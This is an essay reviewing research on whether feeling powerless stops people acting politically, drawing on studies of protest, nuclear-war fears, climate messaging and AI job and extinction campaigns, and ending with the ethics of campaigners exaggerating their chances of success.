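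Campbell, Kotcher and colleagues (2023), in *What motivates people to defend science*, tested parts of the model on a political threat. They surveyed 4,442 Americans who had taken part in the 2017 March for Science, a protest against the Trump administration's treatment of science, 92 per cent of them in person and the rest online. How much people intended to do next correlated with their confidence that they could act, their belief that acting would work, the threat they perceived, their anger and their fear. But because everyone surveyed had already taken part, the survey is a poor test of what stops people from acting.

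### Identity, anger and confidence

Research on protest starts with groups rather than frightened individuals. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) proposes the social identity model of collective action, which begins with whether a person identifies with a group. A driver who thinks of himself as a trucker, and especially as a union man, is more likely to see self-driving trucks as something companies are doing to people like him, and to be angry about it. Identifying with the group also makes him more confident that drivers can win together. His anger and his confidence each make him more likely to join a protest. His identity also has a direct effect, because he feels that a union man ought to turn up.

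Van Zomeren and colleagues combined the results of 182 samples, 53 of which measured efficacy. Efficacy had an average correlation of 0.34 with collective action, compared with 0.35 for a sense of injustice and 0.38 for identity. A correlation of 0.34 means that differences in efficacy account for about 12 per cent of the variation in action. In an idealised group where half the people feel confident and half take part, it would look like this:

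*share of confident people who take part = 50 + (34 ÷ 2) = 67 per cent*

*share of unconfident people who take part = 50 − (34 ÷ 2) = 33 per cent*

That is a large difference, but a third of the people without confidence take part anyway. The correlation also varied widely around the average, from close to zero in some samples to as high as 0.80 in others.

Many of these studies measured support for protest, or an intention to join one, rather than protest itself. Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) later combined 403 samples with 123,707 people and added moral conviction as a fourth motive. The online supplement to their synthesis separates behaviour from intentions and attitudes:

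| Motive | All measures, 2008 | Intentions and attitudes, 2021 | Behaviour, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Injustice | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Efficacy | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Moral conviction | not included | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Efficacy accounts for about 16 per cent of the variation in what people say they would do but only about 6 per cent of the variation in what they do. In the idealised group, 62 per cent of confident people and 38 per cent of the others would take part. Confident people may overstate how much they will do, or obstacles unrelated to confidence, such as work and childcare, may stop them. Selective publication probably didn't inflate these figures, since the correlations for efficacy were slightly higher in unpublished studies than in published ones.

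*Social movements and collective behavior* gives a similar average of 0.36 for collective efficacy, but it pools earlier syntheses, including these two, so it adds little independent support.

Van Zomeren and colleagues found that efficacy predicted action better when people faced a specific new problem, such as higher tuition fees or an unwanted plant nearby, than when they faced lasting discrimination. They suggest this is because lasting disadvantages are harder to change and the people who suffer them have fewer resources. A planned data centre is a specific new problem, but the worldwide race to build more powerful AI has no single site or decision to oppose, so results from local disputes may not apply to it.

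The type of efficacy matters too. In research cited by Campbell and colleagues, people's belief that their own part would add to a group's success predicted whether they intended to sign petitions or demonstrate, but their belief that they could achieve individual goals through their own efforts did not. Ron Theusch could therefore feel unable to control AI and still join a union campaign if he thought his part would help it succeed.

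### Numbness and nuclear war

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 75 survivors of the Hiroshima bombing in 1962. Many told him they had soon stopped feeling anything, although they could see what was happening around them. He called this "psychic numbing". It had protected them from horror they could do nothing about. He later argued that people who had never seen a nuclear explosion were similarly numb, because they knew a war could kill them but carried on as if it couldn't.

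Hanna Segal, a psychoanalyst in London, made a related argument in the 1980s, which Proctor (2024) describes in *Splitting Atomic Minds*. Segal thought that people both knew nuclear war was possible and denied it, and that this let most of them live with the threat without trying to change policy. She wanted to help her patients face the danger, but she thought that treating individuals was not enough and that analysts should also campaign for disarmament.

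Lifton's and Segal's vivid accounts rest on interviews and clinical work, which can't show how many inactive people are numb. Hiroshima survivors had been through a nuclear attack, so what was true of them may not be true of people who hadn't. Someone who doesn't talk about nuclear war may be preoccupied with other things rather than numb.

Surveys gave this more mundane explanation some support. On average, people in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in a Chicago sample that Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw described in *The Threat of Nuclear War* (1983) put it at one in two. People who gave such answers weren't denying that a war could happen, though most thought one unlikely in the next ten years. Tyler and McGraw found that what people did depended on how they interpreted the danger. Those who worked to prevent a war tended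 to think that citizens could prevent it and that they had a moral responsibility to try. Survivalists were more inclined to think that a war was survivable but that people like them couldn't prevent it, and they still acted, by preparing to live through one.

The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed this research in *People's reactions to nuclear war* (1987). Activists seemed to differ from everybody else in their sense of political efficacy and the importance they gave the issue. Fiske was not surprised that most people held horrifying beliefs about nuclear war but felt and did little about it, since citizens respond similarly to many other political issues. She also warned psychologists who campaigned against nuclear weapons not to assume that everyone shared their views. Such campaigners may easily mistake other people's lack of interest for repressed fear.

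Other researchers tried to separate worry from hopelessness. Powell describes a 1986 study in which Diamond and Bachman analysed surveys of American high school seniors from 1975 to 1984. They found that "nuclear anxiety" combined two attitudes, and that students' answers followed a different pattern for each. Students with nuclear concern often worried about the risk of war, while those with nuclear despair expected nuclear or biological weapons to wipe out humanity. A teenager who worries every week may still think a treaty would remove the danger, so asking her about worry can't show whether she has given up.

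An experiment at the University of Connecticut came closest to testing whether fear prevents action. According to *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, frightening people made women more active on the issue and men less active. A statistical model of the same data linked people's intentions directly to denial and to their sense of power over political events, which fits Witte's account. Her account would explain the difference between men and women only if the men felt less able to act. The difference could also easily be due to chance, since it was unexpected and comes from one experiment.

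Fox and Schofield's *Issue Salience, Perceived Efficacy, and Perceived Risk* (1989) tested whether the importance people gave nuclear war, their sense of efficacy or the risk they perceived explained who became active against it. Van Zomeren and colleagues cite it as an example of research on political efficacy and protest, and also alongside a study of Dutch farmers. The farmers' intentions to join demonstrations and blockades predicted well whether they took part over the next two years. This partly answers the worry that intentions don't predict action, although the 2021 synthesis shows that measuring intentions exaggerates the importance of efficacy.

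### How good is the nuclear research?

In their 2026 map of this field, Kause and colleagues found 256 articles published between 1987 and January 2024, and concluded that the research was not yet a fully mature science. Only 22 per cent of the articles used samples that represented the general population, and nine articles, or 4 per cent, studied activists. Only four studies had registered their plans in advance, which helps prevent researchers from picking the results they like afterwards. Most participants lived in the United States, and Britain had the next largest share. Because 84 per cent of authors wrote only one article on the subject, few people checked or built on earlier findings.

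Some of the measures also make the idea of numbing difficult to test. One scale asked whether nuclear war was generally considered a critical issue, whether people tried to learn about it, and whether they discussed their feelings or blocked them. Someone who was bored by the subject could score as numb on most of those questions. Another questionnaire counted thinking about nuclear war, or watching programmes about it, as a form of action. A correlation between these two measures would therefore reveal little about why people don't march. Researchers also relied heavily on self-reports, which can exaggerate the links between beliefs and behaviour.

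In the nuclear studies, as in research on protest in general, people who act tend to believe more strongly that they can make a difference than people who don't. The studies provide much less support for the claim that terror has stopped everyone else from acting.

### Fatalism about climate change

In *Unstoppable Climate Change?* (2019), Adam Mayer and E. Keith Smith examined a belief closer to the one Theusch expressed about AI. They used surveys from several countries to compare people who thought climate change was unstoppable with people who didn't. The fatalists were less likely to have changed their own behaviour to limit climate change and less willing to pay to address it.

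This is what one would expect if fatalism discourages people. But it is also plausible that inaction leads to fatalism, because someone who doesn't intend to give up driving may find it comforting to believe that giving it up would be pointless. Driving less and paying more are also different from political action. A person can think that one household's emissions make no difference, for reasons like Sinnott-Armstrong's, and still vote for a carbon tax. Believing that climate change is unstoppable ought to discourage both personal and political action, since a tax couldn't stop it either. Even then, people may want governments to limit the warming or prepare for it.

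### AI, lost jobs and political engagement

The most direct evidence on AI is about jobs rather than catastrophe. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Respondents tended to think that AI replaced more jobs than it created. Those who thought so were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology, even after the researchers controlled for political views, attitudes to technology and social background.

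The tendency was slight. The average answer in the 2021 data was 3.16 on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so many respondents were probably thinking of factory robots as much as of software that writes.

To test whether the belief causes disengagement, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,202 people in Britain. Some participants read about a future in which AI eliminates more jobs than it creates, and others read about one in which it creates more than it eliminates. Those who read about job losses were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments and thought trust in democracy would erode more. The researchers found the same pattern among 1,200 Americans.

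The job-loss scenario may have made people feel powerless, but the study did not examine the psychological mechanism, as the University of Vienna acknowledged in its announcement, and other explanations fit just as well. Participants may have blamed politicians for letting AI take jobs and wanted less to do with them. They may have disliked AI so much that they did not want to engage with it in any way. The researchers also compared the two scenarios with each other, so the cheerful scenario may explain part of the gap by making people keener to engage. Asking participants whether citizens could influence AI, after the scenario but before the question about engagement, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

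The experiment also measured willingness just after people had read a scenario, and the synthesis of protest research shows that intentions differ from behaviour. Job loss also differs from catastrophe because a driver who expects to be replaced may spend his spare time retraining, which would not help him in a catastrophe.

Pessimism about jobs doesn't stop people from wanting the government to act. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found both widespread pessimism about the effects of AI and automation on work and substantial demand for government intervention. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* found that the 37.5 per cent of respondents who expected AI to replace workers and mainly benefit companies favoured taxing and regulating it. These results don't contradict Granulo and colleagues,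 because saying in a survey that the government should tax AI takes only a few seconds, and a belief can make people want a policy more even if they do less to get it.

### When confidence comes after action

Most of the studies described so far measured beliefs and action at the same time, so they can't show which came first. Taking part can also make people feel powerful. The psychologists John Drury and Stephen Reicher, who studied protests against road building in Britain in the 1990s, found that people who had acted together successfully against the authorities were more confident afterward that they could do it again.

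A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 residents believe that they can influence their council. Friends persuade 100 residents, chosen without regard to that belief, to join a campaign. At first 30 of the 100 feel confident, but the campaign goes well and the number rises to 60. Nobody else changes. A researcher who arrives afterwards would find:

*share of confident residents who took part = 60 ÷ (60 + 270) ≈ 18 per cent*

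*share of other residents who took part = 40 ÷ (40 + 630) ≈ 6 per cent*

Confident residents appear three times as likely to have taken part, although confidence led no one to join the campaign. The mistake of treating confidence as the cause is especially easy to make with measures of past behaviour, such as asking people how many petitions they signed last year, because a belief held today can't have caused what someone did last year.

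Van Zomeren and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that action creates confidence. They reasoned that if it often did, ordinary surveys should show a stronger link between the two than experiments that change people's confidence or studies that follow people over time. The average correlation was 0.36 in both groups. This is reassuring but far from conclusive. The size of an effect in an experiment depends on how strongly the researchers alter people's beliefs, so the match may be a coincidence. The 2021 synthesis classified 216 results on efficacy by whether they allowed any conclusion about cause, and only 7 did.

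Studies that follow activists over time offer a better test, because a belief measured before a protest can't have resulted from that protest. Castiglione, Brick and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering the psychological building blocks underlying climate action*, followed climate activism over time because earlier psychological research had rarely shown what causes people to act. Even in studies like this, confidence and turnout could rise together because an outside event, such as a heatwave, raised both.

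*Social movements and collective behavior* reports that people who take part in successful movements tend to feel more powerful, while failure can leave participants depressed, exhausted and less confident than before. It also cites a survey of protests around the world this century in which more than four in ten movements had some success, but most had none. Some people who feel powerless about AI may therefore be former campaigners, which would suggest that powerlessness doesn't only affect people who never try.

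### Acting without much hope

Some people act without expecting to succeed. Van Zomeren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between action and felt injustice, such as anger or resentment, compared with 0.31 for other measures of injustice, including the perception that something is unfair. Moral conviction is the only motive in the 2021 synthesis that predicted behaviour as well as it predicted intentions. That result comes from only ten measurements of behaviour, so it is much less certain than the figure for efficacy, but it makes sense, because someone who thinks it would be wrong not to sign a petition can sign it without believing it will work.

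An extreme example is the Warsaw Ghetto uprising of April 1943. In *Opportunity, Honor, and Action in the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising of 1943*, the sociologist Rachel Einwohner (2003) argued that hopelessness helped to cause it. The fighters knew they could not defeat the German army. While people in the ghetto still thought they might survive by complying, few supported armed resistance. Once they understood that the Germans meant to kill them all, fighting back became a way to die with honour. The uprising shows that people can act without believing they can change the outcome, but their situation was too unlike a worried voter's to indicate how often despair leads to action.

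People with a low opinion of politicians can also feel anger and duty, as Stephanie Stewart, the Utah teacher, did. Distrust is most likely to discourage people who are not angry, or who think nothing better could replace those in charge.

### Leaving it to others

Confidence can keep people at home as well if, like Olson's self-interested truck driver, they expect others to win without them.

In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Davide Cantoni, David Yang and colleagues tested a version of this. Before a pro-democracy march in Hong Kong on 1 July 2016, they asked students how many of their fellow students they expected to take part, then told a randomly chosen group how many were actually planning to go. Students who learned that more people planned to march than they had thought became less likely to march themselves, and those who learned that fewer planned to march became more likely.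 The students evidently treated other people's efforts as a substitute for their own.

The Hong Kong result seems to conflict with the usual finding that confidence goes with action. One possible reason is that surveys mostly compare people who think a group can win with people who think it can't, whereas the Hong Kong students were learning about turnout. Another is that confident people in ordinary surveys often believe their own participation matters, as van Zomeren's later research on participative efficacy suggests. The Hong Kong march was also an annual event that already drew large crowds. With a new group, someone who hears that 40 people are expected instead of 20 may be more willing to go, because a protest of 20 can look hopeless.

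### Powerlessness and radical action

Feeling powerless may also change what people do rather than how much. *Explaining Radical Group Behavior* (Tausch, Becker and colleagues, 2011) studied 332 German students who opposed tuition fees, 156 Indian Muslims who faced disadvantage and 466 British Muslims who objected to British foreign policy. People with a stronger sense of efficacy were more inclined to join accepted forms of protest, such as petitions and demonstrations, while those with a weaker sense of efficacy were more inclined to support action that broke society's rules, including violence. The researchers suggested that people who expect no improvement may feel they have nothing to lose.

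*From who we are to what we are willing to do* (Lucarini, Cocco and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of the 1965 Watts riots in Los Angeles, in which people who felt more powerless were more willing to use violence. But the paper's own surveys, of 587 people in Chile and 438 in Italy, suggest that the pattern depends on what people feel powerless about. In Chile, people who had more confidence in their group were more willing to take radical action, which is the opposite of what one would expect if despair were the cause. Those who thought peaceful protest worked were less willing. In both countries, people who thought radical action worked were more willing to take it.

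The 2021 synthesis doesn't settle whether efficacy relates differently to violent and peaceful action. Efficacy had an average correlation of 0.31 with measures of action that included violence and 0.37 with those that didn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the measures that included violence often covered peaceful action too, so they could hide opposite effects on the two.

Lucarini and colleagues measured intentions at a single point in time, and very few people who say they would support radical action ever take any. Their distinction is still useful for thinking about AI. A citizen who decides that writing letters doesn't work might give up, or he might start to think that blocking a data centre's gates would work better. In either case, he would get the same low score on a survey that only covered whether people like him can influence the government.

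## Can messages change that feeling, and does action follow?

If feeling powerless keeps some people from acting, campaigners might achieve more by telling them they have influence. Researchers have tested such messages, and frightening ones, about nuclear war, climate change and AI. Their results depend heavily on what they measured, because a message can change what people say they believe or intend without changing how much effort they make.

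### "The Day After"

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the Kansas City area. Some 100 million people watched it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Day After*. Supporters and opponents of a nuclear freeze both saw the film as an argument for one, and many people expected it to shift public opinion.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned households two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. The second time, people were less confident that their own political actions could help prevent a nuclear war, thought they were less likely to survive one, and had less desire to survive. But they were also more likely to say they intended to work against nuclear war, especially if they had seen the film. This conflicts with Witte's model, which predicts that people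 who see a grave danger and no remedy will turn away from it. Perhaps the film made the danger seem so important that people felt they ought to do something, whether or not it would help.

The survey can't isolate the film's effect. Many of the changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute to the publicity around the broadcast. Americans had other reasons to feel gloomy that month, since the first American missiles reached Europe and the Soviet delegation walked out of arms talks.

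Researchers who looked for action after the film found little. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans just before and after the broadcast that evening, and examined messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups. They found no new crusade against nuclear weapons, and views on armaments stayed much the same. The one surprise was that the film seemed to help President Reagan, as people rallied round the flag.

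Viewers may also have differed from other people before they watched. McClenney et al. found that people with a stronger sense of control over political events were more likely to watch, and that watching had no significant effect on their responses. The same researchers' University of Connecticut experiment, in which fear made women more active and men less active, also included a message meant to make people feel more effective. Men who received it were more likely to act than men who received the frightening message, but so were men who received only information. The result doesn't show that building confidence works better than giving people facts.

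### Eleven messages in 63 countries

Researchers can choose at random who reads a message, which they can't do with the audience of a famous film. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, gave 59,440 people in 63 countries one of 11 short exercises about climate change or, for comparison, a passage from *Great Expectations*. Participants then rated some beliefs and policies and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they could volunteer for a tedious task, picking out certain numbers on up to eight pages. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page a participant finished.

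| Outcome | Most effective exercise | Change against the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making its effects feel close to home | +2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter for a child to read in future | +2.6 points |
| Willingness to share a fact | Reading "doom and gloom" facts | +12.1 points |
| Pages of the tedious task | None | No increase |

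The gloomy facts increased sharing the most, which takes only a click, but people who read them planted fewer trees. Three other exercises also seemed to reduce tree planting, possibly in part because these exercises took longest and left people with less time or patience for the task. When the researchers adjusted for this, five of the 11 exercises increased planting. The researchers also asked academics to predict some of the results in advance. For tree planting, the academics' predictions were no more accurate than assuming that no message would have any effect.

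One of the exercises tried to raise collective efficacy by describing joint efforts that had worked, such as protests that affected climate policy and the restoration of the ozone layer. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, a companion analysis of 60 countries, found that the exercise raised both belief and support for policies among people on the left and right. The exercise didn't increase tree planting, even after the adjustment for time, but tree planting was a poor test because people read about what groups can achieve and then could only work alone at a screen.

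In another exercise, participants learned what share of their compatriots considered climate change an emergency. This had no effect on beliefs, support for policies or willingness to share, although it was one of the five exercises that increased tree planting once the researchers allowed for time. According to the theory of pluralistic ignorance, people hold back because they think few others agree with them, so the information should have helped. Correcting people's mistakes about others' opinions may therefore do less for a campaign on AI than the theory suggests.

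### Letters to Congress

In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested political action more directly. They randomly assigned 31,324 Americans to one of 17 exercises or to a comparison group. The most consistently effective exercise combined stories of successful climate campaigns with the claim that taking part makes people happier. It raised an index of public advocacy, which included joining a group's mailing list and promising to attend a march, by 10 percentage points. It raised an index of political advocacy, which included signing a petition and writing to a representative, by 6 points. Further analysis suggested that the exercise worked mainly by strengthening people's belief that action could succeed.

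This is good evidence that a message can raise efficacy and political engagement together. However, the indices combine things people did with things they only promised to do. Even in the comparison group, which saw no message, 65 per cent committed to activities such as attending a climate march, far more than are likely to follow through.

The letters are more convincing, because the researchers delivered them. In the comparison group 41 per cent of people wrote one. An exercise that presented protecting the environment as patriotic had the largest effect on letter writing, multiplying the odds by 1.27:

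*odds in the comparison group = 0.41 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 0.69*

*odds after the patriotic exercise = 0.69 × 1.27 ≈ 0.88*

*share who wrote = 0.88 ÷ 1.88 ≈ 47 per cent*

That is about six extra letters per 100 people. A campaign would probably get far fewer, because these people had already agreed to take a survey and had the form in front of them. The researchers contacted participants again two weeks later, but only a quarter replied, too few to tell whether the effect lasted.

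### A petition about AI

The survey that found pessimism about jobs among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy also included an experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). In October and early November 2024, the researchers showed randomly chosen participants a statement by an invented politician. The optimistic version predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version called the future uncertain and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing. A comparison group of 3,304 people saw no statement.

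The statements changed opinions in the expected directions. In the comparison group, 64 per cent of people wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

Participants could then choose one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements, or decline to sign any. In the comparison group, 45 per cent said they would sign one. The optimistic statement reduced this share by 3.0 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5, while the pessimistic one had no significant effect.

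Far fewer people signed than said they would. Across the whole sample, about 43 per cent said they would sign and about 3 per cent did:

*people who said they would sign = 0.43 × 11,418 ≈ 4,900*

*people who signed = 0.03 × 11,418 ≈ 340*

Only about one in 14 of the people who promised to sign the petition did so. This was partly because the polling company wouldn't allow a link to the petition at the point where people made their choice, so the link came at the end of the survey, after more questions. People also had to go to another website and put their name to a political demand. Supporters face similar small obstacles when a campaign emails them.

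The researchers couldn't tell which statement each real signer had read, so the drop of about 3 points refers only to promises to sign. If real signatures fell in the same proportion, a statement would have reduced them from 3 per cent to about 2.8 per cent, a difference that hardly any campaign would notice. In a follow-up with 2,991 of the participants about two months later, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on their policy views.

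Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, and that this helps explain why politicians had avoided the subject. Their result may be narrower, because every statement ended with a politician promising to act, and some readers may have decided they could leave the matter to him, much as the Hong Kong students stayed at home when they expected a bigger march. The statements were also about jobs and the economy. None described a catastrophe or told readers they could prevent one, so the experiment didn't test whether greater confidence leads to action.

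Telling people that AI will soon take their jobs doesn't seem to mobilise them either. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults, telling some of them that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), worry about unemployment rose modestly, but support for policies such as retraining and a basic income barely changed. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry, perhaps because people found the earlier dates hard to believe. Some people may therefore ignore a warning because it is too alarming to be credible, rather than because they are numb or fatalistic.

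### Should campaigners talk about extinction?

People who want the public to press for safer AI disagree about whether to mention extinction. Some would rather talk about jobs, children and electricity bills, because they think talk of extinction sounds like science fiction or frightens people into giving up. Others reply that people won't demand protection from a danger they haven't been told about.

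The case against mentioning extinction relies heavily on an October 2025 test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which it was the weakest of six themes, behind themes such as jobs and children. The test used 18 messages, three per theme. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and the participant picked the one most likely to make them act and the one least likely. The researchers' summary that extinction came last in every group is slightly too strong, since it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

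This method ranks messages but doesn't measure whether any of them works. If 30 people in 100 would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 28 after reading about extinction, extinction could still rank last, even though a campaign would lose few signatures by using it. The top-ranked message could also persuade nobody to act. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

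A British experiment came closer to measuring action. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. Its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, included a workshop for practitioners, so it evidently hoped campaigners would use the results. According to *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*, a technology entrepreneur's post on the forum LessWrong, environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58 and extinction 14. Because the top theme scored exactly 100, the index probably shows the order of the themes better than the distance between them. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which fits the research on protest.

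More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, compared with about 3 per cent in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues. The British participants had spent time reading about a particular harm, but they also took part about 17 months later, when AI was more prominent in the news, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the messages.

The same post contrasts the 300 people at PauseAI's London march with more than 1,800 who signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison is unfair, because signing a petition takes far less effort than marching. The post also reports experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Stories about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. This answers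 the common objection that talking about extinction distracts people from immediate harms, but it doesn't show that greater concern leads to action.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that people can take extinction seriously when someone explains it at length or gives a real example. In March, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and answered questions. Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 people's answers before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent.

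The rise in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. Participants chose from seven broad ranges, and the median moved from one range to the next. The average rose by only 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Those who knew little about the subject changed most, with nine out of 15 raising their estimates and none lowering them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. People who go to a talk about extinction are already unusual (before this one began, 93 per cent thought reducing the risk should be a global priority), and some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. The survey also measured only belief, so we don't know whether people who raised their estimates went on to take political action or just worried more.

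In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who gave continuous reactions as they listened to a script about AI. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two versions of the script. The first cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its claims about catastrophe, which convinced liberals fairly well but did not convince conservatives. The second described the Hugging Face breach instead. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

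The improvement may not be due to the story alone. Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, including replacing an argument that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanising. The groups were also small and made up of different people each time. Still, the finding helps to explain why other tests had gone badly, since people who are told only that AI could kill everyone have to trust whoever says it. Participants in the first round supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for those policies might not need to mention extinction. It would be hard to justify a ban on superintelligence without mentioning it, though.

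The audience matters as well. ControlAI won over many British politicians by talking about extinction in private meetings. A politician who spends an hour with a briefer can raise objections and hear answers, as the Harvard audience could, but most voters see a sentence or two on a phone.

### After the alarm of 2026

Most of these tests took place before the public knew about the Hugging Face breach, Jacob Coxon's resignation or the executives' calls for a slowdown. Engagious' second round suggests that extinction may now be a stronger message, and the 115 million views of Coxon's post show that a warning of death by the end of the decade can hold people's attention. But that attention may not lead to action, since gloomy facts in the climate experiment made people more willing to share but less willing to work.

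The ranking of themes doesn't seem to have reversed. In the autumn poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, twice as many people saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs as saw a high risk of extinction. But the poll measured fears rather than responses to messages, and people can act on a fear they think fairly unlikely to come true. Nobody has yet published a test of whether talk of extinction leads to more letters, donations or votes than it did in 2025.

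Such a test would also be harder to run than before. By late September about seven in ten Americans had followed the news that AI companies wanted to slow down, so a comparison group that reads nothing about AI during an experiment would already have heard much of the message. Schofield and Pavelchak had the same difficulty in 1983, when people who hadn't watched the film changed along with those who had. A new experiment could find that a warning has no effect because the news had already influenced both groups.

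### What may a campaigner promise?

Since stories of success seem to encourage people, campaigners have a reason to exaggerate. In the winning exercise in the study by Goldwert and colleagues, participants read that climate campaigns "can be very successful!", with the Sunrise Movement's part in the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act as the example. The exercise didn't mention how often campaigns fail, or how certain it is that the law would have been weaker without the activists. In July 2025, Congress cut back many of the law's climate subsidies. Readers could easily overestimate their chances after reading the message, even though it wasn't false. Neither of the large climate experiments tested a version that included failures, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on leaving them out.

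The AI petition *Sign if you agree protect people not Big Tech's profits* (August 2026) tells readers that by signing they will "help make this the largest public campaign on AI in history". If the campaign becomes that large, everyone who signs will have helped. But a large campaign may not have much influence, as the 195,000 messages to Congress suggest, and the petition's wording makes it easy to confuse size with influence.

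Some optimistic claims are defensible because making them may help make them true. Suppose a bill will pass if 10,000 people write, and each will write only if she expects the others to. An organiser who announces that thousands of people are going to write may cause them to do so. This defence fails for claims about a single supporter. "Your letter will change your senator's vote" is almost certainly false, and it stays false however many people believe it. A campaigner who says it also denies the reader the chance to decide whether the likely result is worth half an hour of her time. Drawing on Parfit's argument, the campaigner could honestly say instead that one letter has a very small chance of mattering and that a great deal is at stake.

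Honest figures need not discourage people. ControlAI could tell its British supporters that each politician it won over by email took 1,000 to 2,000 emails, and that an email takes five minutes. Some people would decide to do something more useful instead, which would be a good result. People often misjudge which actions matter. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme et al., 2025) cites research showing that people favour recycling over flying less, although flying less does more good. Similarly, overstating the effect of signing a petition could keep a supporter away from a council meeting where her vote or voice would count for more.

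Researchers face the problem too. Battiston and colleagues added about 30 fake signatures to each petition in each country, partly so that people wouldn't worry about being identified. Across three petitions in three countries, there were about 270 fake signatures and roughly 340 real ones. They did this for an experiment, but a campaign that took the same petitions to a minister would badly misrepresent public opinion. Vlasceanu and colleagues decided not to deceive participants, and didn't test some messages about what other people do because they lacked true figures for every country.

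Exaggeration can also cost a campaign its supporters later. As the Amsterdam survey and the research on failed protests suggest, people who run into the limits of their influence tend to lose confidence. An invented example shows how this could add up. A group has 10,000 supporters and runs five campaigns, all of which fail. If it is honest, 20 per cent of them act each time. If it promises victory, 30 per cent act the first time, but a quarter of those still active give up after each defeat:

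*actions with honest appeals = 5 × 2,000 = 10,000*

*actions with exaggerated appeals = 3,000 + 2,250 + 1,688 + 1,266 + 949 ≈ 9,150*

Exaggeration is still ahead in total after four campaigns but behind after five. Nobody has measured how quickly supporters of AI campaigns become discouraged, so in practice exaggeration could fall behind much sooner or never. The example does show that exaggeration is most tempting to campaigners who believe time is nearly up, as many people who worry about AI do. A campaigner who thinks next month's vote is the last chance to prevent a catastrophe has little reason to preserve her supporters' trust. If she is wrong, she and other groups will need those supporters again, and people who feel misled by one AI campaign may not open an email from the next.
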